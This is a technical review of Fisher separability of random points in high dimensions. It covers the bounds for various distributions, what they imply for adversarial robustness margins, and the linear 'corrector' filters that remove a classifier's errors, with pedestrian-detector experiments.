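Log-concave distributions include the uniform distribution on any convex body, the normal distribution and many distributions with heavier tails. For independent points from any isotropic log-concave distribution, the known guarantee is Fisher separability with α = 1 for

M ≤ a exp(b√n),

where a and b are positive and depend only on η. This grows more slowly than any exponential of n. Grechuk and colleagues prove that √n cannot be replaced by any higher power of n, using points whose coordinates are independent and follow the Laplace distribution, a two-sided exponential. The density is

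2^(−n/2) exp(−√2(|x₁| + … + |xₙ|)),

and every coordinate has mean 0 and variance 1.

With α = 1, a pair is inseparable when the sum of the n terms xᵢ(yᵢ − xᵢ) is at least zero. Each term has mean −1, so the sum is usually close to −n, but a single coordinate can outweigh the rest. For example, if x₁ lies between √n and 2√n and y₁ is at least 3√n, the first term is at least 2n, which usually makes the sum positive.

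Such a coordinate is rare, but its probability decays exponentially in √n rather than in n. A Laplace variable with variance 1 exceeds s with probability (1/2) exp(−√2 s). The condition on x₁ therefore holds with probability about (1/2) exp(−√2 √n), and the condition on y₁ with probability (1/2) exp(−3√2 √n). Both hold with probability about (1/4) exp(−4√2 √n).

The M points can be divided into M/2 disjoint pairs, which are independent of each other. If M grows as exp(bn^(0.5+ε)) for some ε > 0, the number of pairs eventually far exceeds the reciprocal of this probability, and at least one pair almost certainly fails. The argument works for every α up to 1, because lowering α only makes separation harder.

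The counterexample concerns very high dimensions. At n = 100, the probability of the exceptional coordinate is about 7 × 10⁻²⁶, too small to matter for any real data set. At n = 1,000, the exceptional coordinate limits M to about 10³⁸, compared with 1.3 × 10⁷⁵ for the normal distribution.

The multivariate exponential distribution also has exponential tails, but it is in the table with a positive exponent b because, after whitening, its tails decay faster as n grows, while the Laplace coordinates keep the same tail in every dimension. A typical point of the multivariate exponential distribution has length close to n, so whitening shrinks the data by a factor of about √n, and the density becomes proportional to roughly exp(−√n‖x‖). The probability of a coordinate of size √n is then exponentially small in n.

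### How strong log-concavity restores exponential growth

A strongly log-concave density falls at least as fast as a normal density in every direction, which rules out the exceptional coordinate. Let h be any function whose values at any two points differ by at most the distance between them. If the distribution has constant γ, then h exceeds its mean by s or more with probability at most exp(−γs²/2). The probability of a deviation of size √n is therefore exponentially small in n.

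The proof by Grechuk and colleagues applies this inequality twice. First, fix x. The projection of y onto the direction of x has mean 0, so it reaches α‖x‖ with probability at most exp(−γα²‖x‖²/2). This is tiny unless x is short. Second, the length of x is itself such a function, so it rarely falls far below its mean μ. The variance of the length is at most 1/γ, and the mean of ‖x‖² is n for isotropic data, so μ² is at least n − 1/γ. Splitting the cases at ‖x‖ = μ/(1 + α) makes the two bounds equal and leads to the condition

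M < √(η/2) exp(α²(γn − 1)/(4(1 + α)²)).

A more careful average over ‖x‖ improves the exponent to b = γα²/(4(1 + α²)), which is the version in the table.

Isotropic data have variance 1 in every direction, and that variance is at most 1/γ, so γ cannot exceed 1. The standard normal distribution has γ = 1 and can be used to test the general theorem. At n = 100, the theorem guarantees 7,974 points, while the exact limit is 14 million. The exponents are closer, at 0.125 for the theorem and 0.173 for the exact limit.

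Strong log-concavity is sufficient, but not necessary, for the number of separable points to grow exponentially with dimension. The uniform density in a ball is flat, so it has no positive γ, yet it allows more points than any other distribution in the table. Growth is also exponential for log-concave distributions whose density depends only on ‖x‖, because the lengths of their sampled points concentrate around the mean. For these distributions, Grechuk and colleagues prove that separation is guaranteed when M < √η exp(0.07n), for n up to 4,000. The exponential distribution belongs to this class and has b = 0.131, so no guarantee for the whole class could double the 0.07.

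### Independent coordinates

Another approach drops log-concavity and assumes that the coordinates of each point are independent and lie between 0 and 1. Let σ₀ be the smallest standard deviation of any coordinate. In 2017 Gorban and Tyukin proved that M points are separable with probability above 1 − η if

(M + 1)² < (η/3) exp(nσ₀⁴/2).

They said this was far from optimal. It allows only 141 points at n = 500 and η = 0.01, even with σ₀ = 0.5, the largest possible value.

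At that value, every coordinate must be 0 or 1 with equal probability. All the points are then corners of the cube, at the same distance from its centre. With α = 1, two points are inseparable only if they coincide, which has probability 1/2^n. The true limit is therefore about √η × 2^(n/2), or 1.8 × 10⁷⁴ points at n = 500.

Grechuk and colleagues close much of this gap. They write the condition for inseparability as a sum of n independent terms and apply Hoeffding's inequality, which bounds the deviation of such a sum using only the range of each term. In their version, σ₀² is the average variance of the coordinates, so a few nearly constant coordinates weaken the bound only slightly. Measuring positions from an arbitrary point of the cube gives M < √η exp((16/25)nσ₀⁴), which allows 48.5 million points in the same example. Measuring from the centre narrows the range of each term from 5/4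 to 9/16, which raises the coefficient to 256/81 and the limit to about 8 × 10⁴¹ points.

The factor σ₀⁴ makes these bounds weak when the coordinates vary little. With σ₀ = 0.2 and n = 1,000, the bound from the centre of the cube allows 15 points. Bernstein's inequality uses the variance of each term as well as its size, and for data whose mean is at the centre it yields

M < √η exp((12/25)nσ₀²).

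In the same example, this bound allows 21.8 million points. It is the better bound when σ₀ is below about 0.39. The dependence on σ₀² cannot be improved, because some pairs of distributions in this class produce an inseparable pair with probability (1 − 2σ₀²)^n.

Knowing the exact distribution gives a much stronger bound than knowing its variance. For the uniform distribution in a cube, where σ₀² is 1/12, the Bernstein bound allows 5 points at n = 100, while a bound calculated specifically for that distribution allows 1.3 billion. The second bound uses Chernoff's inequality, which gives the best possible exponent for sums of independent, identically distributed terms.

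Gorban and Tyukin had already found in 2017 that the share of separable points in a cube was well above their theoretical estimate. For each of several dimensions up to 5,000, they drew 100 samples of 20,000 uniformly distributed points and tested 4,000 points from each sample. To guarantee that all 20,000 points are separable with 99% probability, their formula requires about 7,350 dimensions, whereas the newer one requires 53.

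### Dependent points

The theorem for dependent points in a cube requires the average conditional variance σ₀² to exceed 1/(16α²). With α = 1 and the maximal σ₀ of 0.5, it allows 6,691 points at n = 100, compared with 37.9 million for independent points. At n = 200 it allows 440 million. Lowering σ₀ to 0.4 reduces that last figure to 40, because the variance is then closer to the threshold of 1/16.

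A construction by Grechuk and colleagues shows why the theorem does not extend further. Let y be a random corner of the cube. A separate coin toss decides whether each coordinate of x equals that of the cube's centre or that of y. The two values are 1/2 apart, so the coordinate's conditional variance given y is exactly 1/16. Measured from the centre, each coordinate of x is either 0 or equal to that of y, so (x, y) = (x, x). The pair is therefore always inseparable, in any dimension, even though the n coordinates of x are random and independent given y.

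### Perturbed data

In randomly perturbed data, each fixed point y moves to a random position x in the ball of radius ε around it. A hyperplane perpendicular to the displacement x − y gives an explicit bound for such data.

The displacement is random, so it is nearly orthogonal to any fixed direction and to the positions of the other points. Choose a small distance s and project every point onto the direction of the displacement. With high probability, the other points all have projections of at most s, the starting position y has a projection of at least −s, and the displacement is longer than 2s. The projection of the displaced point x is then greater than s, which separates x from the other points.

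The model needs many dimensions. For 100,000 points and ε = 1/2, the bound is vacuous at n = 500 but guarantees separability with probability 0.9998 at n = 1,000. The guaranteed probability reaches 0.95 at n = 5,000 with ε = 1/5, and 0.96 only at n = 20,000 with ε = 1/10. The theorem guarantees that separating hyperplanes exist even when the original positions are unknown, but constructing them requires those positions.

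### Mixtures and clusters

Data in clusters often have a density that is a weighted sum of simpler densities, called components. Suppose that each component i is strongly log-concave with constant γᵢ, has mean mᵢ and has expected norm μᵢ, the average length of its points measured from the origin. Grechuk and colleagues prove exponential separation under the condition

‖mⱼ‖ < αμᵢ for all i and j, including i = j.

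The limit is

M < √(η/2) exp(min γᵢγⱼ(αμᵢ − ‖mⱼ‖)²/(2(α√γⱼ + √γᵢ)²)),

with the minimum over all pairs of components. The same formula holds if the points are independent but each has its own strongly log-concave distribution.

The condition comes from comparing a point x from component i with a point y from component j. The Fisher hyperplane of x is about αμᵢ from the origin, and the projection of y onto the direction of x has mean at most ‖mⱼ‖. If this mean is below αμᵢ, y crosses the hyperplane only through a large deviation, which is exponentially unlikely. If the mean is above αμᵢ, the theorem gives no guarantee.

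Consider two equally large normal clusters in 100 dimensions, with variance 1 in every direction and centres on opposite sides of the origin, each at distance d from it. Points in different clusters are easy to separate because they lie in opposite directions. Points in the same cluster are harder to separate because they share a large common component. Their inner product is about d², and the squared length of each is about d² + 100. With α = 0.8, a typical pair from the same cluster is inseparable once d exceeds 20. The theorem's condition fails earlier, at about d = 13.3, because it allows for the worst direction of x.

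Whitening removes the difficulty in this example. It reduces the total variance along the line between the centres from 1 + d² to 1, so each centre is less than 1 from the origin, while a typical point has length close to 10. More generally, if a cluster contains a share β of whitened data, its centre is at most 1/√β from the origin, since otherwise that cluster alone would contribute a variance above 1 in the direction of its centre. A few large clusters that each spread through most of the dimensions therefore satisfy the condition comfortably.

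Small, tight clusters can violate it. The centre of a cluster with 0.1% of the data can be as far as 31.6 from the origin, about three times the typical length of a point in 100 dimensions. If the cluster is also narrow, its points have nearly the same direction and length, so they can't be separated from each other at any α clearly below 1. A narrow cluster close to the origin causes a different problem, because its small μᵢ limits how far away every other component's centre can be.

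Grechuk and colleagues consider the mixture theorem general enough for most practical purposes, because mixtures of log-concave densities can approximate any distribution with exponentially decaying tails. But the approximating mixture must also satisfy the condition on the means. Many narrow components can reproduce almost any density, but ‖mᵢ‖ is nearly equal to μᵢ for a narrow component, so the condition fails when α is much below 1.

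## When does separation guarantee robustness to small perturbations?

Fisher separability with a threshold α below 1 leaves a gap between x and the other points, and a hyperplane in the middle of this gap still separates them after any small enough change to the points. This guarantee covers only the individual stored points. For a classifier to be robust for a whole class, including members outside the training data, the classes must lie far apart compared with their spread.

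### The margin that a threshold provides

Suppose that x is Fisher separable from every point y of a set Y with threshold α, so that (x, y) < α‖x‖². Take the hyperplane

(z, x) = ((1 + α)/2)‖x‖²,

which is perpendicular to x and lies halfway between x and the original Fisher hyperplane. The distance from a point z to it is |(z, x) − ((1 + α)/2)‖x‖²| / ‖x‖. For z = x this equals (1 − α)‖x‖/2. For z = y it is larger, because (x, y) is below α‖x‖². So x and all the points of Y stay on their own sides as long as each of them moves by less than

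t = (1 − α)‖x‖/2.

The guarantee holds even if someone who knows the hyperplane moves all the points at once, each in any direction. It follows directly from the definition of Fisher separability. The only probabilistic part is whether the inequality in that definition holds before the points move.

The shortest path from x to the boundary leads towards the origin, which is the mean of the data after centring. With α = 0.8, an attacker reaches the boundary by mixing nine parts of x with one part of the mean.

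The Fisher hyperplane's distance from x is a fixed fraction of ‖x‖ in every dimension because its normal is x itself, whereas a hyperplane with a random normal usually passes within 3‖x‖/√n of x.

A wider margin requires a lower α, which lowers the limit on the number of points. The table shows the trade-off for a whole set of independent, uniformly distributed points in a 100-dimensional ball, with a failure probability of η = 0.01.

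| Threshold α | Guaranteed radius | Number of points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1.6 × 10¹⁴ |
| 0.9 | 0.05‖x‖ | 8.2 × 10¹¹ |
| 0.8 | 0.1‖x‖ | 2.2 × 10⁹ |
| 0.7 | 0.15‖x‖ | 2.9 × 10⁶ |
| 0.6 | 0.2‖x‖ | 19,491 |
| 0.5 | 0.25‖x‖ | 400 |

For α = 0.7, Grechuk and colleagues list 1.9 million points, using a formula they derive for thresholds below about 0.71. The table instead uses their simpler bound, √(2η)(2α)^(n/2), because it allows 2.9 million points at this threshold.

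Going from a radius of 0.1‖x‖ to 0.25‖x‖ reduces the limit from billions of points to hundreds, although more dimensions make up for this.

The radius is below ‖x‖/2 even when α is very small. Two nearly orthogonal points of equal length are about 1.41‖x‖ apart, so a hyperplane midway between them has a margin of about 0.71‖x‖, the largest possible. For a typical pair, the guarantee at α = 0.8 is about a seventh of that margin.

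### Which perturbations the radius covers

The radius is a Euclidean length. An attacker who may change every coordinate by up to s, as in the panda example, has a different budget. The best attack shifts each coordinate of x towards zero, and it reaches the boundary when

s = (1 − α)‖x‖²/(2‖x‖₁),

where ‖x‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the coordinates. For standard normal data, ‖x‖² is about n and ‖x‖₁ is about 0.8n. With α = 0.8, the hyperplane then tolerates a shift of about 0.125 in every coordinate at once, whatever the dimension.

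The radius is measured in whitened coordinates, where the unit of length in each direction is one standard deviation of the data. A tiny change in the original coordinates can be large after whitening if the data vary little in that direction. Suppose the data have 100 uncorrelated coordinates, half with standard deviation 1 and half with standard deviation 0.1, and let α = 0.8. In whitened coordinates, the radius is 10% of the length of x. In the original coordinates, the same hyperplane is about 0.14 from a typical x, whose length is about 7.1, so the radius is about 2% of that length. Changes along directions dropped before whitening are harmless because preprocessing removes them.

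In practice, the mean and covariance are estimates. Grechuk and colleagues note that exact whitening may be unavailable for high-dimensional data. They expect the same qualitative behaviour if the remaining covariance matrix is well-conditioned, meaning that its largest and smallest variances are similar. The margin formula holds in any coordinates in which x satisfies the Fisher inequality, but fewer points satisfy it when the data are poorly prepared.

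An error in the mean, for example, adds the same vector e to every point. If two points have equal length ‖x‖ and are nearly orthogonal to each other and to e, the error makes them inseparable once ‖e‖² exceeds ‖x‖² × α/(1 − α). Wider margins (smaller α) therefore need more accurate centring, since the error required falls from 2‖x‖ at α = 0.8 to ‖x‖ at α = 0.5.

### Random inputs and chosen inputs

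The theorems that bound the probability of separation apply only to a random x. An attacker who knows Y and can choose x freely can always prevent separation by placing x in an excluded ball.

An attacker who can choose any input can also defeat an existing hyperplane. The half-space on x's side is unbounded, so multiplying any input that has a positive inner product with x by a large enough number puts it in that half-space. A system could block this attack by rejecting inputs of abnormal length.

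An attacker who has to start from a random x and can move it only a short distance is much weaker. If the hyperplane is already fixed, the attacker has to move x farther than the margin to cross it. If the system computes the hyperplane from the altered input, the attacker has to push x into an excluded ball. The volume argument still works in this case if the radius of each excluded ball is increased by t, the farthest the attacker can move x. Let x be uniform in the 100-dimensional unit ball, with α = 0.8 and t = 0.1. Each enlarged ball has a radius of at most 0.725, so it fills at most 0.725^100, or about 10⁻¹⁴, of the unit ball. For any fixed set Y of up to about 9 × 10¹¹ points, there is then at least a 99% probability that the attacker can't push x into an excluded ball. Without an attacker, x is outside every excluded ball with the same probability for up to about 2.6 × 10¹⁸ points.

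### Other classifiers can have much smaller margins

This margin is specific to the Fisher hyperplane, and another classifier that labels the same points correctly may have a far smaller one. Suppose M points of length ‖x‖ are exactly orthogonal and each is labelled +1 or −1. The widest-margin hyperplane through the origin that classifies them all correctly has a normal equal to the sum of the points, each multiplied by its label. Its distance from every point is ‖x‖/√M, which is a tenth of ‖x‖ for 100 points and a hundredth for 10,000, although each point's own Fisher hyperplane can have a margin close to ‖x‖/2.

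A network can be more robust if it uses different neurons for different points. One measure of robustness is the Lipschitz constant, the largest change in a function's output per unit of distance. A function that equals +1 or −1 at each data point and has Lipschitz constant L cannot change sign within a distance 1/L of any data point. Bubeck, Li and Nagaraj (2020), in *A law of robustness for two-layers neural networks*, use this measure and conjecture that, for most data sets of M points, every two-layer network with k neurons that fits the labels perfectly has a Lipschitz constant of at least √(M/k), up to a constant factor. *A law of robustness for two-layer neural networks with arbitrary weights* (2026) gives a precise version for random points on a sphere with random labels and no limit on the size of the weights.

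If the conjecture holds, a network needs about one neuron per data point to keep its Lipschitz constant bounded as M grows, although it can fit the labels with only about one neuron for every n points. For a million points in 1,000 dimensions, about 1,000 neurons could fit the labels, but the Lipschitz constant would be at least of order 32. A classifier with one Fisher hyperplane per point is about as large as the conjecture requires for a bounded Lipschitz constant. Bubeck and colleagues proved the conjecture when M is close to n and, for polynomial activation functions of degree p, when M is close to n^p.

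Training may also fail to find a robust network even when one exists. *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks* (2022) considers two-layer networks and nearly orthogonal data points of length √n. Some networks classify these points correctly and tolerate perturbations of length proportional to √n. But gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps, converges to networks in which a much smaller perturbation flips the predicted label of every training point. The same perturbation works against every two-layer network that training might produce. The theorem excludes clustered data, and it covers only about √n random points, far fewer than the exponentially many covered by the separation theorems.

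### Why robust points do not make a robust class

The separation theorems hold however the points are labelled. Suppose that all points in a data set are Fisher separable from each other with threshold α, and build a classifier with one detector for each point. The detector for x fires when an input z satisfies (z, x) > ((1 + α)/2)‖x‖², and the classifier then returns the label of x. This classifier labels every point in the data set correctly, even after any perturbation smaller than (1 − α)/2 times the smallest norm in the data set. For 2.2 billion points drawn uniformly from the 100-dimensional unit ball, the smallest norm is typically about 0.8, so with α = 0.8 the classifier tolerates perturbations of size up to about 0.08.

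The construction works for any labels, including labels assigned by tossing a coin. No classifier can predict the coin-toss label of a new point with better than 50% accuracy, so robustness at the stored points does not by itself guarantee accuracy on new points.

The detectors would almost never respond to a new point from the same distribution, so the classifier would reject it. Such a point is almost always separable from the stored points, for the same reason that they are separable from one another. With α = 0.8, the detector of x fires for z only if x is inseparable from z with threshold 0.9. The bound for uniform points in a ball puts the probability of this below 1.5 × 10⁻²⁶ in 100 dimensions. Even with 2.2 billion detectors, the chance that any of them fires is below 4 × 10⁻¹⁷.

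Members of a real class resemble each other more than random points in a ball do. Suppose they share a mean at distance d from the origin and differ from it by random, nearly orthogonal vectors of length s, as the points of a normal cluster do. With α = 0.8, a detector accepts a typical new member once d reaches 3s, but the stored members stop being separable from each other at d = 2s. This conflict is general, because if a detector accepts a new point, adding that point to the data set makes the set inseparable at threshold α.

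Several papers study robustness at stored points, which they call robust memorisation. *The Cost of Robustness* (2025) defines it as giving the correct label throughout a ball around each stored point. If the radius exceeds half the smallest distance between points with different labels, two balls with different labels overlap, so the task is impossible. *Logarithmic Width Suffices for Robust Memorization* (2025) bounds the radius that a network of a given width can achieve, and assumes a minimum distance between points with different labels for the same reason.

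These balls contain almost none of the inputs that a classifier will receive. For the 2.2 billion points above and a radius of 0.08, they fill less than 10⁻¹⁰⁰ of the unit ball's volume. Class-level robustness requires a boundary that is far from nearly all members of each class, stored or not. It does not require points of the same class to be separable from each other.

### The gap between classes

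Zhang's theorem concerns two classes but gives no margin. It assumes independent coordinates, bounded total variance, different class means, and a projection direction w that is not perpendicular to the difference between the means. It states that, for large enough n, a random X from one class and a random Y from the other satisfy (w, X) > (w, Y) with probability close to 1. This orders the two projections but does not bound their distance from a boundary, and the theorem does not specify how large n must be. Even the ordering fails in the example of two overlapping normal classes.

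Bounded total variance does not imply low intrinsic dimension, although Zhang equates the two. Dividing an n-dimensional standard normal vector by √n reduces its total variance to 1, but the vector still varies in all n dimensions.

Zhang recognises that a random direction is nearly perpendicular to the difference between the means, and suggests starting from the line that joins them. Along this line, Chebyshev's inequality, on which Zhang's proof also relies, does give a margin if the gap is large enough. Let the means be 2d apart, let v be the variance of each class along the line, and place the boundary halfway. A random member of either class then lies on the correct side and at least t from the boundary, except with probability at most

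v/(d − t)², for t < d.

Suppose the total variance is 1, spread evenly over 1,000 coordinates, and the means are 1 apart. Then v = 0.001, and at most 1.6% of each class is within 0.25 of the boundary. If all the variance lies along the line between the means, v = 1 and the bound is useless in any dimension. The guarantee depends on the ratio of d to the square root of v, so a high dimension helps only if it makes v small.

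### Robust training data and robust predictions

For two normal clusters, Javanmard and Soltanolkotabi (2022), in *Precise Statistical Analysis of Classification Accuracies for Adversarial Training*, found exactly when a hyperplane can separate the training data with a given margin. The clusters have variance 1 in every direction and centres on opposite sides of the origin, each at distance d from it. The number of points M and the dimension n grow in proportion. Below a critical value of M/n, a hyperplane through the origin almost certainly exists that puts every training point on the correct side and more than t away. Above that value, almost certainly none exists. For Euclidean perturbations, their formula is equivalent to

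critical M/n = max (1 − u²) / E[(g + t − ud)₊²].

Here u is the cosine of the angle between the hyperplane's normal and the line through the centres, and the maximum is over all u. E is the average over a standard normal variable g, and (·)₊ replaces negative values with 0. When t = 0 and d = 0, the critical value is 2. This agrees with Cover's count, in which half of all labellings are separable when there are about two points per dimension.

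They also give the accuracy of such a hyperplane, Φ(ud − t), on new points that an attacker may move by up to t. Here Φ(a) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below a. Since u is at most 1, the accuracy cannot exceed Φ(d − t). The table gives the values of both formulas for clusters with d = 2.

| Attack size t | Critical number of training points per dimension | Best accuracy on attacked new points |
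|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20.7 | 97.7% |
| 0.5 | 6.0 | 93.3% |
| 1 | 2.1 | 84.1% |
| 1.5 | 0.88 | 69.1% |
| 2 | 0.43 | 50% |

The last row shows that a classifier can be robust on its training data but not on new data. With 300 training points in 1,000 dimensions, there is almost certainly a hyperplane that separates the classes and lies more than 2 from every point. But no such hyperplane does better than chance on new points under an attack of size 2. The training points are separable because there are so few of them, and most of their margin comes from accidental features of the sample.

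These attacks are also short compared with the data. A point in 1,000 dimensions has a length of about 32, so t = 2 is 6% of it. To tolerate attacks of a fixed proportion of the length, d has to grow with √n. In 10,000 dimensions, for example, d has to be about 12 to keep 97.7% accuracy under attacks of 10% of the length.

Adversarial training, which fits the model to the worst perturbation of each training point, does not help here. Javanmard and Soltanolkotabi show that it has no effect on ordinary accuracy when the training data are robustly separable and the perturbations are Euclidean. Gradient descent converges to the hyperplane with the widest margin, and an attack of size t reduces every hyperplane's margin by the same amount, so the same hyperplane still has the widest margin.

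A fitted mixture can also provide a guarantee for an individual new input. *Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces* (2026) scores each class using its mean, covariance matrix and prior probability. If the highest-scoring class leads by enough, no perturbation up to a given size can change the label. In the simplest case, where every covariance is the identity, a perturbation of length t changes the lead over a rival class by at most 2t times the distance between the two means, so the label is safe when the lead exceeds this for every rival. The certificate does not show that the label is correct. If the perturbation is made to the image, the guarantee also requires a bound on how much the pretrained network magnifies it.

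### How much data a robust boundary takes

A learner may need many examples to find a perfectly robust hyperplane, even if one exists. *Sample Complexity of Robust Linear Classification on Separated Data* (Bhattacharjee, Jha and Chaudhuri, 2021) studies classes that some hyperplane separates with every point at least a distance t from it. The paper compares the ordinary error with the robust error, which also counts correctly classified points that have an adversarial example within t.

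Suppose first that t is the widest margin any hyperplane can achieve. For every learning algorithm, there is a distribution on which the expected robust error after M examples is at least of order n/M. On the same distribution, the hyperplane with the widest margin on the training data has an expected ordinary error of order 1/M. In 1,000 dimensions, robust learning may thus take a thousand times as many examples as ordinary learning, up to constant factors. This is because many hyperplanes classify the data accurately but only one is perfectly robust, and the learner needs enough examples near the edges of both classes to find it.

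The dependence on dimension disappears if the classes are further apart. Let γ be the distance left between the boundary and the data after an attacker moves every point by up to t. Bhattacharjee and colleagues train a perceptron, a linear classifier that changes its weights only after a mistake, on the worst perturbation of each example. The expected robust error is then at most of order (Δ/γ)²/M, which does not depend on n. Here Δ is the diameter of the region the perturbed data can occupy. The bound is useful when γ is a reasonable fraction of Δ, but as γ approaches zero, the first case applies again.

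### Attacks that leave the true label alone

Some perturbations change the true class as well as the classifier's answer, so a robust error that counts all perturbations within t can exaggerate a classifier's weakness. Vilucchio, Zdeborová and Loureiro (2026), in *On the Existence of Consistent Adversarial Attacks in High-Dimensional Linear Classification*, single out the attacks that change only the classifier's answer. In their basic model, the correct label depends on the score (w*, x), where w* is the true weight vector, and the classifier uses an imperfect estimate w. An attack is consistent if it changes the classifier's label without changing the true score, so it must be perpendicular to w*.

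Only the part of w that is perpendicular to w* can help such an attack. Call this part w⊥. A consistent Euclidean attack of size t exists exactly when

t‖w⊥‖ ≥ |(w, x)|.

If m is the cosine of the angle between w and w*, then ‖w⊥‖ = ‖w‖√(1 − m²). For normal inputs with the same variance in every direction, scaled to have a length of about 1, the probability that an attack exists is

2Φ(t√n √(1 − m²)) − 1.

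A classifier with m = 0.99 mislabels about 4.5% of ordinary inputs when the true labels contain no noise. For this classifier, consistent attacks a tenth as long as the input exist for 11% of inputs in 100 dimensions, 34% in 1,000 and 84% in 10,000. An error that has little effect on ordinary inputs can therefore leave most of them open to attack when n is large.

These figures come from a model with no gap between the classes. The inputs form a single round cloud that the true boundary cuts in half, so a typical input is about 1/√n from the boundary. The perceptron result shows that classifiers can be much more robust when the classes are separated. Consistent attacks also become less likely if the cloud's variance is concentrated in a few directions and the true weight vector lies along the one with the most variance.

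More training data brings w closer to w*. In the calculations of Vilucchio and colleagues, the standard robust error and the error from consistent attacks both fall as M/n grows, and the second falls faster. But for the continuous weight distributions they consider, even the best possible estimator has m below 1 at any finite M/n, and its ordinary error shrinks only in proportion to n/M. To keep consistent attacks of a fixed relative size rare as n grows, √(1 − m²) must shrink like 1/√n. Since the ordinary error is roughly proportional to √(1 − m²) when m is close to 1, this suggests that M must grow at least like n^1.5.

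## Can separation be used to repair a classifier's errors?

A hyperplane that separates a known error from recorded correct cases can serve as a filter on an existing classifier, removing the error without retraining. In tests on a pedestrian detector, such filters removed individual false alarms without losing any correct detections. They are a much weaker defence against adversarial examples, because an attacker can look for errors that no one has recorded.

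### How a corrector works

A corrector is a small classifier that engineers add to an AI system without changing the system itself. It combines a rule for recognising situations where the system is likely to err with a replacement output for those situations. According to *Correction of AI systems by linear discriminants*, an ideal corrector is simple, learns without an iterative search, preserves the system's correct behaviour, and can fix new errors without undoing earlier fixes.

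To build one, engineers first combine some or all of the system's inputs, internal signals (such as hidden-layer activations) and outputs into one vector for each recorded situation. Someone also has to label the errors, for example by inspecting the outputs or comparing them with another system's. The engineers then centre and whiten the vectors.

Next they compute the Fisher discriminant between errors and correct cases. If the two groups have means m₋ and m₊ and covariance matrices S₋ and S₊, the normal of the hyperplane is

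w = (S₊ + S₋)⁻¹(m₋ − m₊).

With a single error, S₋ is zero, and after whitening w is the error's vector. The last step is to set a threshold c. Gorban and colleagues use the smallest value of (w, x) among the known errors, so that all of them fall on the error side. The corrector then calculates (w, x) for each new situation and overrides the output if the result is at least c. In a detector, the override can cancel the detection. A classifier with many labels also needs a way to choose the new label, which the separation theorems do not provide.

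For a single error, this choice of c puts the hyperplane through the error, so the corrector misses an input shifted even slightly towards the mean. A lower c lets the corrector catch inputs near the error but also makes it flag more correctly classified inputs.

### Why the side effects should be small

If x is the error and Y is the set of recorded correct cases, the prototype theorem predicts that one hyperplane can usually separate x from Y, even when Y is very large. For example, if errors and correct cases were standard normal in 50 dimensions, the earlier bound for normal data would give about a 0.3% chance of failing to separate an error from 114,000 correct cases. Retraining the classifier instead needs the full training set and may introduce new errors.

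A volume bound in *High-dimensional separability for one- and few-shot learning* also limits false alarms on future inputs. Suppose the hyperplane lies at distance h from the centre of the unit ball, and the density of a new correct input is at most C/(rⁿVₙ). The probability that this input falls on the error side is then at most

(C/2)(√(1 − h²)/r)ⁿ.

With n = 100, h = 0.8, r = 0.75 and C = 1, this is about 10⁻¹⁰.

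Learning to recognise a class from a single labelled example is known as one-shot learning. A corrector built from one error does this, but it is useful beyond that error only if later errors resemble it. As with the detectors for single stored points, if errors of one kind share a mean at distance d from the origin and differ from it by nearly orthogonal vectors of length s, one example is enough when d is more than 3s. With more examples, d can be smaller. The average of k such errors has squared length d² + s²/k, and its inner product with a typical new error is about d². A hyperplane placed nine tenths of the way to this average therefore catches the new error when

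d > 3s/√k.

Nine examples are therefore enough if d is greater than s. Averaging works because it cancels the features specific to each example. If the errors have nothing in common, d is zero and adding examples does not help.

### The pedestrian experiments

Gorban and colleagues published their main tests in 2019. They trained VGG-11, a convolutional network, to detect pedestrians, using 114,000 images with pedestrians and 375,000 without. The network classified all of these images correctly but still raised false alarms on new ones. The correctors used 4,096 internal signals from one of the network's last layers and were designed only to cancel false alarms.

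The signals varied mainly in a few directions. Two standard tests suggested keeping 13 or 45 of these directions, and the researchers tried keeping from 50 to 2,000. The table gives the main results, including some for a support vector machine (SVM), which searches for the best hyperplane.

| Corrector | Correct detections used to measure the cost | False alarms removed | Correct detections lost |
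|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperplane without whitening | 114,000 training images | 1 at a time, in 25 trials | 2.1% on average |
| Fisher, 50 or 2,000 directions | 114,000 training images | 1 at a time, for 25 errors | 0 |
| Fisher, more than 87 directions | 114,000 training images | 25 together | 0 |
| SVM | 2,896 in a video of Nottingham streets | 13 of 189 | 0 |
| SVM | 490 in the INRIA test set | 31 of 31 | 1 |
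| SVM | 4,288 in a street video from ETH Zurich | 9 of 9 | 118 |

The first two rows show how much whitening matters. Without it, removing one false alarm cost about 2,400 correct detections on average.

Separating 25 errors at once worked better than the theory of random points would suggest. The average of 25 unrelated errors is only a fifth as far from the centre as each error, so the hyperplane has to lie much closer to the centre. In 87 dimensions it would be about 1.9 standard deviations away, and about 3% of normally distributed correct cases would fall on the wrong side. None did, which suggests that the errors resembled each other or lay unusually far from the centre.

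For each video, the researchers built a new corrector from that video's own false alarms, so the number removed is mainly evidence that a hyperplane could separate known errors. The Fisher corrector generalised somewhat in the Nottingham video, where it removed considerably more false alarms than it was built from, although false alarms within one video can be very similar. It also lost more correct detections as more errors were used to build it.

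The videos are a better test of side effects than the training images, because the SVM had learned from those images what a correct detection looks like. The results varied widely. In the INRIA set, the corrector removed 31 false alarms and lost one correctly detected pedestrian, but in the Zurich video it lost 13 correct detections for every false alarm it removed.

### Errors that come in clusters

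If a system makes several kinds of error, the average of all the errors can be close to the centre of the data, and a single hyperplane will then flag too many correct cases. *High-dimensional separability for one- and few-shot learning* proposes a multi-corrector, which groups the known errors into clusters and gives each cluster its own corrector. A dispatcher assigns each new case to the most suitable corrector, which decides whether to override the system's output. When someone labels a new error, the dispatcher updates the clusters and the relevant corrector recalculates its hyperplane.

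The paper supports this design with a theorem that treats each cluster as a ball of radius R. To separate whole clusters instead of points, the proof enlarges the excluded balls to a radius of at most

ξ = 1/(2α) + R(1 + 1/α).

A cluster with a random centre is then separable from any fixed set of fewer than η(r/ξ)ⁿ/C other clusters, with probability above 1 − η. With α = r = 0.9, R = 0.1, C = 1 and η = 0.01, this allows 92,600 clusters in 100 dimensions, compared with about 9 × 10¹⁸ single points. Each cluster may contain any number of points, so the theorem can cover data with dense clumps. But the clusters have to be small, and with these constants the guarantee disappears when R reaches about 0.16.

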